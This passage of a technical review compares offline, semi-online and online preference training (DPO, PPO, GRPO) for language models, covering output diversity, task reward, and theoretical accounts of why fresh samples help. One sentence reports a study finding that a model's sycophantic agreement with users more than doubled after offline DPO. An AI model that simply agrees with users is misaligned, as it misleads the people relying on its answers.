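| GRPO | The model's own | 0.35 | 58.8 |
| ORPO | Stored | 0.32 | 35.3 |
| DPO | Stored | 0.24 | 58.1 |
| PPO | The model's own | 0.21 | 59.7 |

GRPO, DPO and PPO reached almost the same win rate on these articles, so their diversity scores are easier to compare than usual. DPO, the offline method, scores between the two that train on the model's own responses. KTO and DPO used the same human judgements in different formats, but their diversity scores differ by more than those of GRPO and DPO. The choice of loss therefore seems to affect diversity at least as much as the source of the responses. PPO also ranks differently here than in Kwon and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a run's settings matter too.

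Karouzos and colleagues then replaced the human preferences with pairs of summaries of the news articles, in which a larger model's summary was always preferred to the original. Diversity of meaning fell to 0.07 or 0.08 with the offline methods. PPO and GRPO, which used a reward model trained on the same pairs, scored 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the DPO model's summaries followed a template that opens with "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the larger model's summaries and about 0.2% of the human ones. All of the preferred responses and none of the rejected ones came from the larger model, so copying its style was an easy way to lower the loss.

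The variety that stored data add therefore depends on their source. Training on DeepSeek-R1's responses gave a maths model new ways to reach correct answers, while training on the larger model's summaries gave a summariser one consistent style.

### Does off-policy training itself preserve variety?

Comparisons of DPO with PPO or GRPO change both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, using DPO both offline and online. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed data format. Any correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, so the reward favoured no particular name. But even before this training, the model chose "Astrid" more than 10% of the time.

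DPO made the people the model invented less varied, and online DPO did so more than offline DPO. Lanchantin and colleagues point to a feedback loop in which less varied responses lead to less varied training pairs, whereas a fixed dataset keeps its original variety. The result supports the case for off-policy data, but it comes from a single prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues also chose each run's checkpoint by its formatting reward, so the online model may have moved further from its starting point than the offline one.

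They then changed how they chose the pairs. Their method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but uses the most unusual good response as the preferred one and the most typical bad response as the rejected one. On the persona task all valid responses have the same reward, so both responses in a pair are valid (apart from some extra pairs that reject an invalid response). The preferred response might have a rare name, for example, and the rejected one "Astrid". In the running example, C would beat A in such pairs, which changes the reward that the pairs imply and therefore the target.

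With these pairs, the online version's answers were up to 9% more varied than the offline version's. They were also up to 30% more varied than the starting model's and up to 45.6% more varied than online DPO's, with quality at least as good. Training on fresh responses thus seems to amplify whatever the pairs favour. Online training lost more variety than offline training when ordinary pairs did not reward it. It helped when the pairs rewarded rare answers, because fresh responses kept revealing which of the model's current answers had become too common.

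Lag can also make a model look more varied simply by slowing its training, as it seemed to do with PPO in Noukhovitch and colleagues' summarisation experiments. A model that has changed less will usually have kept more of its original variety, so a fair comparison requires equal reward or equal divergence rather than equal numbers of updates.

OAPL kept its entropy while GRPO's collapsed, and OAPL was also more accurate, so slow progress can't explain the difference. But OAPL also uses a different loss from GRPO, and its target changes with the sampler. Fawkes and Hartford found that changing only the loss, with the same lag and target, is enough to change a policy's entropy. To attribute OAPL's result to old responses, one would have to compare it with a run that uses the same loss but refreshes the sampler after every update. Both runs would need a fixed reference model and β, and the different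 correct solutions would have to be counted once the two policies had reached the same accuracy.

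## Task reward: results of offline, semi-online and on-policy training

In most direct comparisons, offline DPO has achieved lower task reward than methods that keep sampling from the model during training. The early comparisons also changed the loss and the reward signal, so they could not isolate the effect of where the responses came from. A later study kept the DPO loss and varied how often the model generated new responses. On most of its tests, generating them every 10 to 100 updates closed nearly all of the gap.

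### DPO against PPO in 2024

In early 2024, DPO led many academic benchmarks, while PPO had been used to train successful products such as ChatGPT. Xu and colleagues compared the two on dialogue and competitive programming. They also tested iterative DPO, a semi-online method with long gaps between refreshes. In each round, the model generates new responses, a reward model or a set of tests labels them, and the latest model becomes the reference model.

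For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on about 170,000 human comparisons and scored its replies with a reward model that was not used in training. For programming, they used Code Llama 34B, and PPO training gave a reward of 10 to a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The APPS columns below give the percentage of problems solved in five attempts. For CodeContests, they sampled 1,000 programs per problem, checked them against the tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten.

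| Method | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| Offline DPO | 0.611 | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

PPO scored highest in every column. Offline DPO failed completely on CodeContests. After one pass through the dataset's correct and incorrect programs, the model wrote many meaningless code fragments.

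Iterative DPO used programs the model had recently written and still performed worse than supervised fine-tuning, so out-of-date responses can't fully explain DPO's failure at programming. The preference pairs may also have contributed. When none of the model's five programs for an APPS problem passed the tests, Xu and colleagues used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Such a pair contrasts human code with the model's own, so the model could lower its loss by imitating human style without solving more problems.

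PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch of 64 and no normalisation of advantages, it solved only 18.0% of the introductory APPS problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%, but this also changes the training objective. Together, these changes added 26 points, more than tuned PPO's 10-point lead over iterative DPO. On Code Llama 7B, even tuned PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning.

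A separate experiment on safety shows how much DPO depends on its data. The starting model had been fine-tuned on general instructions, and after DPO on a dataset of safety comparisons, only 55.4% of its responses were safe. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this share to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. None of these changes required new responses from the model.

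Iterative DPO reached a safety rate of 99.7% in two rounds, about the same as PPO's 99.5%, but its responses were much less helpful. On a helpfulness scale where zero is the dataset's official model, iterative DPO scored about −3, while PPO scored 4.5 from the same starting model. Iterative DPO also took its labels from a learned reward model instead of the dataset, so its gain in safety over offline DPO has more than one possible cause.

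### A smaller gap with the same labelled pairs

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the same labelled pairs and prompts. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and were tested on five preference datasets with up to 60,908 pairs each. PPO's reward model was the same size as the policy and was trained on the same pairs.

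Ivison and colleagues found that PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, but its mean lead across 11 benchmarks was only 0.7 points. On UltraFeedback, the best dataset, DPO raised the average from 56.8 to 61.0 and PPO to 62.2. The choice of dataset mattered far more, as DPO's average ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets they tried.

The average difference between PPO and DPO is small, but the differences on individual skills are larger. PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and led on every coding dataset. It was also 1.3 points better at reasoning, perhaps because PPO-trained models more often wrote out their working. DPO was 2.5 points better at truthfulness. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where it scored 79.4 and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four safety datasets, the two methods were within a point of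 each other.

Because PPO has a separate reward model, researchers can also enlarge that model and train on prompts that have no labelled responses. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school maths from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points. With the larger reward model and prompts from the maths benchmark's own training set, accuracy reached 62%, compared with 46% before preference training.

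PPO's reward model also in effect labelled thousands of new responses. Running online DPO with the same reward model would have separated the effect of these responses from the effect of PPO's loss.

### Offline, semi-online and online DPO

Lanchantin and colleagues made that kind of comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, which varied the refresh interval $s$. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths and on chat. The maths problems came from a filtered set of about 260,000, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, both chosen at random. For chat, they used 1,000 real user prompts, and each pair contained the responses that an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored highest and lowest.

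The maths columns give average accuracy over 50 attempts per problem. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's replies to those of a baseline model. The AlpacaEval column uses GPT-4-1106 as the judge and adjusts for length, and the Arena-Hard column uses GPT-4o.

| Training | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
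| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO scores well below the methods that use refreshed responses. On Math500, offline DPO gains 6.3 points over the starting model, and online DPO gains another 5.0. Online DPO and GRPO differ by 0.6 points, which is less than the standard error of either score. Refreshing the responses every 100 updates works as well as refreshing them after every update.

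The gap between offline and online DPO is even larger for chat. Online DPO scored 29.9 points higher on AlpacaEval, and semi-online DPO with a refresh every 10 updates recovered 28.4 of those points. On Arena-Hard, where the gap was 12 points, refreshing every 10 updates recovered less than half of it, while refreshing every 5 recovered nearly all of it. Online DPO scored 8 points above GRPO on AlpacaEval but 4 points below it on Arena-Hard, so neither method has a clear advantage.

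The chat runs also give a cleaner comparison of offline, semi-online and online training, because all the DPO runs used β = 0.01 and a fixed reference model and so shared the same loss and target. In the maths runs, the reference model stayed fixed in offline training but was updated with the generator in semi-online and online training, which may account for part of the 5-point gap. GRPO used a much smaller β than DPO on both tasks, so the comparison between the two losses is not exact.

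Repetition could also explain part of the offline chat run's disadvantage. With 1,000 prompts and batches of 32, a run of 1,500 updates uses each prompt about 48 times. If the offline run reused the same pair of responses each time, it trained on far fewer distinct responses than the online run.

Further experiments on maths suggest that the exact form of the loss matters little. Pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, which makes fuller use of each group, barely changed DPO's results, and adding the GRPO loss to this version made little difference either. A supervised term on the preferred response didn't help, and Lanchantin and colleagues point out that the preferred responses had not become much less likely in these runs. GRPO's settings made more difference than the choice between GRPO and DPO, as its Math500 score rose from 55.7 with groups of four to 58.1 with groups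 of eight.

This result is hard to reconcile with the failure of iterative DPO on APPS. The two studies differ in task, model and how often they refreshed the responses. The maths study also skipped problems for which the model produced no correct answer, instead of using a solution from another source. Online DPO can match a policy-gradient method, but not under every training recipe.

### Keeping refreshed training stable

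Refreshing the responses during training can cause their length to drift. In the maths task, short responses were more likely to be correct at the start of training. With a fixed reference model, online DPO could then make answers shorter and shorter until accuracy fell. Updating the reference model along with the policy prevented this collapse. In the chat task, the reward model gave higher scores to long replies, so lengths tended to grow. Lanchantin and colleagues chose their checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward to limit this effect.

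DPO training also diverged suddenly in many runs. This happened less often with a larger epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that stops it from taking full-sized steps when gradients are close to zero. Refreshing every 100 updates was too unstable for chat with these settings, although it worked well for maths. The longest usable interval therefore depends on the task and the optimiser as well as the loss.

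### OffSeeker

The case for fully offline training is strongest when each new response is expensive. A research agent, for example, may search the web a dozen times before it answers a question. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent without any online reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful research sessions generated by stronger models. The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each new task, and another language model scored them. For DPO, they paired the two best attempts at each task with the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

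The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues tested WebExplorer-8B themselves. BrowseComp and its Chinese version contain questions that require long searches, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of expert-level questions.

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
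| OffSeeker, fine-tuning only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker, with DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B, online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average. OffSeeker beat WebExplorer on three benchmarks and trailed on three, and their averages were almost the same (35.9 and 36.2). It trailed on both versions of BrowseComp and on XBench, the tests closest to the deep searches it was trained on. The two agents were trained on different data, so these results compare their whole training pipelines.

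Some of the gains from DPO are small in absolute terms. The text-only version of GAIA has 103 questions, so a gain of 3.9 points is four more correct answers. In a separate test of context length, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA with its full context window. If this was the same model, its score varies between runs by more than DPO added.

The gain over the same agent's fine-tuned version is a fairer measure of what each kind of training contributes. Online reinforcement learning barely changed DeepDive-9B's scores, which fell 0.6 points on BrowseComp-ZH and rose 0.7 on BrowseComp. But it raised the scores of WebSailor-V2, which has 30 billion parameters, by 15.8 and 10.9 points on these benchmarks, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 2.4 and 2.2. OffSeeker matches some older agents with about 30 billion parameters, but the best online-trained agents of that size score far higher.

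Zhou and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO to measure the cost of online training. Fifty updates required about $350 of web searches, and each took 20 to 30 minutes. They tracked this model's score on a sample of BrowseComp-ZH but did not compare it with OffSeeker across the six benchmarks, so the experiment provides only limited evidence of the benefit of online training.

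The paper puts the search cost of training OffSeeker at zero, but this leaves out the searches that the model made while producing its training data. Four attempts give at most four pairs, so 21,000 pairs require at least 21,000 attempts, compared with 51,200 in the GRPO run (50 updates on 128 tasks with 8 attempts each). However, the searches for OffSeeker's data only have to be run once, and other developers can then train on the released data.

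### Offline policy gradients for code

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, went further and used no responses from the model. Their training set contained 8,321 Python programs that people had submitted for 609 problems, along with the recorded result of running each one. The reward was 1 for a program that passed its tests, −0.1 for one that failed them, and −1 for one that didn't compile.

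The loss was a policy gradient, not DPO. It compared each program with three others for the same problem, as GRPO does, but without clipping or importance weights. Training took between 35 minutes and six and a half hours on one GPU. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model, at its best learning rate, solved on the first attempt in MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks.

| Model | Before training | Best result | Passes at best result | After 10 passes |
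|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

The gains are large, but several of the starting scores are suspiciously low. The models were base models without instruction tuning. In the printed examples, the smallest Qwen model repeated the problem and then produced unrelated words before training, but wrote a correct function afterwards. Much of the improvement may come from learning to answer with a program. Supervised fine-tuning on the accepted submissions might teach this just as well, and without that comparison it is unclear how much the rewards contributed. Qwen 7B's rise from 64% to 79% is more persuasive evidence that the rewards helped, because that model could already write working programs.

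The best results also come from picking the best of 10 checkpoints at several learning rates by their MBPP scores. When Anand and colleagues retrained the smallest model for another experiment, it peaked at 42% instead of 48%.

None of these models was trained online. The nearest on-policy baselines are CodeRL and PPOCoder, two older methods applied to a different, 770-million-parameter model. On the introductory problems in APPS, the smallest Qwen model's first-attempt score rose by 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 for CodeRL and 1.6 for PPOCoder, although only the CodeRL and PPOCoder models were trained on APPS. This is encouraging for a method that uses little compute, but it doesn't show what GRPO would have achieved on the same Qwen model.

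### Why the code models collapsed

Five of the six models had lost most or all of their ability by the tenth pass. The loss explains how this can happen. Suppose each answer has its own logit, $z_y$, and appears in the stored data with frequency $q(y)$. The advantages average to zero over the data, so the push on an answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim q}\left[A(y')\log\pi(y')\right]=q(y)\,A(y).$$

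The right-hand side does not depend on the current policy, so the push never weakens. In the running example, the wrong answer D has a frequency of 0.40 in the reference model's data and an advantage of −0.60, so the push stays at −0.24. The on-policy push depends on D's current probability and advantage, and would be only −0.004 once D's probability had fallen to 0.004.

A's lead over B grows here too, but unlike in on-policy training the growth never slows, because the pushes stay at +0.20 for A and +0.036 for B. In this simple setting the policy would eventually always answer A, which still earns full reward. A real network shares its parameters between answers, so endlessly pushing up some programs can damage all its other outputs.

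The measurements fit this account. Anand and colleagues compared the score of each token in the stored programs with that of the model's highest-scoring token. The gap started near zero, then widened for both correct and incorrect programs. In two runs that collapsed to 0%, the variance of the log-probabilities exceeded 3,000. It stayed below 0.12 in runs with very low learning rates, which avoided collapse but barely improved.

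Early stopping avoids the worst of this. Replacing the stored programs with different submissions for the same problems also helped, returning the gap to nearly zero and raising the smallest model from 42% to 46%. The new programs also came from people, so in this case the benefit came from data the model had not yet trained on, rather than from its own samples.

### Preference training first, verifiable rewards second

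Zhao and colleagues observe that strong systems now combine several training stages, and a common open recipe is supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The order in which models are trained on different rewards can matter. Lanchantin and colleagues trained some models on both chat and maths, using online DPO throughout. The AlpacaEval scores here use GPT-4o as the judge, so they are not comparable with those in the earlier table.

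| Training data | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Maths only | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Maths, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then maths | 54.7 | 71.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 |

Training on chat alone made the model much worse at maths, and training on chat after maths removed the earlier gain in maths. When the model trained on chat first and maths second, it kept most of the benefit on both tasks. The three-stage recipe also uses this order, with the learned reward (here, for chat) before the verifiable one (for maths).

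*Tulu 3* (2024) describes an influential version of this recipe. Its DPO stage used 354,192 preference pairs, with responses from other models and from the fine-tuned model about to be trained. The developers call these data on-policy because they include that model's own responses, but the dataset stayed fixed during training, so this report counts the stage as offline. The developers chose DPO for its simplicity and low cost rather than investigate PPO at this stage. The final stage, which used verifiable rewards, improved results on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

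### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports a score after every stage of a similar recipe for reasoning models. Its DPO stage used 200,000 prompts and no responses from Olmo. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred responses, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. Further training the fine-tuned Olmo model to imitate the stronger model's responses made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the two models' responses improved it.

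The last stage used a version of GRPO without a KL penalty on about 105,000 prompts in maths, code, instruction following and chat. A judge model supplied the rewards for chat. The developers stopped training the 32-billion-parameter model after 750 steps, but later continued to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
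| AIME 2025 (maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (maths) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Average of all 17 scores | 69.7 | 71.7 | 73.4 | 76.3 |

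DPO added 2.0 points to the average, and the first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added 1.7. Nearly three quarters of the reinforcement learning gain came from the two instruction-following benchmarks, and the training prompts for this skill used the same kinds of constraint as the tests. On the other 15 scores, DPO added 2.6 points on average and the first 750 steps added 0.5. Offline pairs from other models thus produced much of the gain in this recipe.

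Longer reinforcement learning brought further gains in maths and puzzles, and performance was still rising when the developers ran out of computing power. It also returned the AlpacaEval score to its level before DPO. The 7-billion-parameter model followed a similar pattern overall. DPO added 2.2 points to its average, and reinforcement learning added 2.8.

These figures don't show which method is better, because the two stages used different data and the second started from a better model. The stages seem to complement each other, since *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning.

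The reinforcement learning stage was slightly off-policy because the generators and the trainer ran asynchronously. For the 32-billion-parameter model, generating responses took about five times as much compute as training on them, and the trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for data. The DPO stage needed no new responses during training.

The DPO stage also changes behaviour that the benchmarks do not measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often models simply agree with the user. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 pipeline, this rate more than doubled after DPO on offline data and stayed high through later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Preference pairs that contrasted a strong model with a weak one raised the rate more than pairs judged by a GPT model.

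## Why fresh samples raise task reward

When a program checks each answer, new responses help because each check can provide information that the stored data did not contain. It is less clear why they help when the training signal comes from human preferences. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs and then scores the policy's own responses, while DPO trains the policy directly on the same pairs. RLHF often gets better results, even though both methods learn from the same human judgements.

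### Why the two methods should agree

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) connects the puzzle to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory under which processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. A reward model is a processed version of the human labels, so its scores for new responses contain no new information about what people want.

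RLHF and DPO provably reach the same policy under three assumptions. The reward model and the policy's implicit reward must be able to represent exactly the same reward functions. Training must find the exact optimum at every stage. Finally, the network must be able to represent the policy that minimises the DPO loss.

The reward model and DPO both minimise the Bradley–Terry loss over the same set of functions, so they learn the same reward. DPO's policy is the tilted distribution for that reward, which is also the target of reinforcement learning. For example, suppose annotators prefer B to D 80% of the time and β = 1. The reward model learns a reward gap of log 4 between B and D, so reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of B against D by 4, from 0.225 to 0.9. DPO's loss is lowest when its implicit reward gap is $h=\log4$, which gives the same odds.

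The proof does not depend on how many pairs there are or which responses they contain. So if fresh samples help in practice, at least one of its assumptions must fail.

### The same loss on stored and fresh responses

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gap when using the IPO loss throughout and changing only where the responses came from. The study used four public preference datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat (from Chatbot Arena). An 11-billion-parameter model relabelled every pair in place of human judges.

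The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, trained on the relabelled pairs and so learned directly from the judge's labels. The online policy trained on its own new responses. A preference model of the same size, trained on the relabelled pairs, chose the winners, so its choices only approximated the judge's. Online training still generally won more comparisons at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best score was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for the other two. Tuning is unlikely to explain it, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training and only one for online.

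They then tested five explanations. One was that online data just cover more kinds of response. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. When the pairs were in random order, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling hurt performance only when it was heavy.

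Tang and colleagues also tested whether the stored responses were too poor to learn from. They replaced both responses in each pair with much better ones from the finished online policy, but a policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with one response from the starting model worked better, so whether the model might plausibly write a response seems to matter more than how good the response is.

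The third explanation was that preference models rank pairs of responses more accurately than policies do. A policy ranks a pair by assigning one response a higher implicit reward. Preference models were more accurate, but a policy's ranking accuracy did not predict the quality of the responses it generated. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. Online policies ranked slightly under 50% correctly, which is no better than guessing, but generated better responses.

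This split between judging and writing makes sense because an offline policy can learn to rank stored pairs correctly while shifting probability to responses outside the data. Online training compares responses the policy is currently likely to write, so each update directly affects what it writes next.

The fourth test replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on most of the datasets. But with this loss, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the order of the data seems to matter mainly for losses that also lower the probability of the losing response. The last hypothesis was that larger policies would close the gap. The gap did narrow as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but slowly.

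The equivalence theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. An optimal policy would rank pairs of its own responses correctly, but the trained policies did no better than chance, whether they were trained online or offline. Real training runs therefore end far from that optimum.

### The coverage argument

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states more precisely the idea that stored data miss important responses. It measures coverage by the largest value of $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over all responses, assuming that the reference model generated the pairs. A large ratio means that the policy generates some response much more often than it appears in the data.

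DPO and IPO need global coverage, which means that for every possible policy, the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's stays below a constant $C$. Because a policy could put all its probability on any single response, the reference model would have to give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. RLHF needs only local coverage, where the limit applies just to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. If $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the reference model's responses, the loss in the penalised objective is at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in both cases. For RLHF, $C$ can be the smaller, local constant.

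RLHF can do this because its learned reward is bounded. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2, the KL penalty keeps any response from becoming more than about 148 times as likely as it was under the reference model. An answer that the reference model gives one time in a million will stay rare, however much the reward model overrates it. DPO's implicit reward has no such bound, which violates the theorem's assumption that the two methods can represent the same reward functions.

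Song, Swamy and colleagues show how DPO can fail even when it has learned the rewards almost perfectly. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward that is too low by just 0.01 for both responses lowers their probabilities by about 9.5%. The lost probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. This counterexample is stronger than an earlier one by Xu and colleagues, in which DPO's reward could be arbitrarily wrong. In both cases, the divergence would be finite for a real language model.

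The bounds are too loose to predict actual scores. Even with a ratio of 148, a typical reward error of 0.01 allows a loss on the order of 1, the whole range of the reward. Local coverage is also a stronger assumption than it sounds, because a policy with a KL divergence of 0.48 nats, the same as the tilted distribution in the running example, could give a one-in-a-million response almost 5% of the time, a ratio of about 49,000.

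Missing coverage is not always harmful, because a network can generalise correctly to responses outside the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues give an example with three responses that start with equal probability, where the model's score for the second is always the average of its scores for the other two. Suppose the third is the best, but the data contain only comparisons in which the second beats the first. Training lowers the first score and raises the third. Once these scores have moved by 1 each, the probabilities are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both responses in the data have become less likely and the best one more likely, which is the benign kind of likelihood displacement.

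Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), a practical test of the argument, adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from the policy's own fresh responses. It uses no reward model and no new labels, so the fresh responses only limit how far the policy moves. The table shows results on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Model | Method | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from the reference model |
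|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5 | 49.0 |

HyPO won more comparisons than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. On a chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 30.7, compared with 28.4 for DPO. But its win rate on summaries was still below PPO's, so controlling the divergence explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

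Some of DPO's weaknesses are unrelated to coverage. The trade-off between prompts that Hu and colleagues proved, for example, arises even when the reference model generated the response pairs.

### When the best responses are rare

If coverage is the problem, fresh samples should help most when the starting model seldom writes the best responses. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with rewards based on length. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the best ones were far from what the model usually wrote. In another, the best length was the dataset's average of 203, which the model already produced often. A third task also rewarded short responses, but most of the responses in its preference data were unusually short.

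One experiment varied how many responses a PPO policy generated before each set of updates. Fresher responses sped up progress on both tasks that rewarded short responses, and the gap was wider when the preference data were skewed. Freshness made almost no difference on the task that rewarded average-length responses. Similarly, online DPO beat offline DPO and PPO on the two short-response tasks but performed about the same as them on the average-length task.

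The delays in these PPO experiments were small. The largest batch had 256 responses and each update used 64, so no response was more than three updates old. Even this slowed training, which is surprising because semi-online DPO on maths lost nothing with a refresh every 100 updates. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that PPO is more sensitive to lag than online DPO. Tajwar and colleagues also compared runs after equal numbers of updates, so their results partly measure speed. Using the same responses for eight PPO updates instead of one did little harm.

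The length tasks also show that fresh samples help the policy find better short responses only if the reward model scores those responses correctly, including any shorter than those in its training data. A reward model can easily extend the rule "shorter is better", but one for helpfulness may be wrong about unfamiliar responses. The coverage argument doesn't explain why a reward model would generalise better than a policy trained on the same pairs.

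### Judging may be simpler than writing

Swamy and colleagues suggest that a reward model generalises better because it has a simpler function to learn. Judging whether a summary includes the main points of a post may take a fairly simple rule, while writing such a summary requires choosing every word with the rest of the text in mind. If neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data, the reward model can learn a good rule from a limited number of preference pairs. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the pairs but correspond to no simple rule.

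The equivalence theorem seems to rule this out, since every policy has an implicit reward and every reward has an optimal policy. But converting one to the other is much harder in one direction. To get the reward from a policy, we add up the log-probabilities of the tokens. To get the policy from a reward, we need the probability of each next token, which depends on the rewards of all the ways the text could continue:

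$$Q(s,a)=\log\sum_{y\ \text{starting with}\ s,a}e^{r(y)}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is the next token and $Q$ is the token's score before normalisation. We omit the reference model for simplicity. For a 53-token summary and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the score of the first token is a sum over about $10^{244}$ continuations. A network trained with DPO has to learn these scores directly from the preference pairs, while a reward model only has to learn $r$.

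### Controlled tests on summarisation

Swamy and colleagues compared offline and online training on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Both kinds of run used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, or about 2.3 million per run. A reward model trained on the human preference pairs from the offline runs scored these summaries, and the best and worst for each post became a new pair. The researchers used GPT-4o to evaluate the results.

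Online training from the fine-tuned model had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than offline DPO. The gap stayed about the same when they trained on smaller fractions of the human pairs. A round of online training after offline DPO also improved the policy more than a second pass of offline DPO did. Much of this is consistent with their explanation, and they ran further tests against the alternatives:

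- Extra samples might make the optimisation easier, even if they contain no new information. Adding new prompts nearly tripled the amount of online training data but barely changed the win rate.
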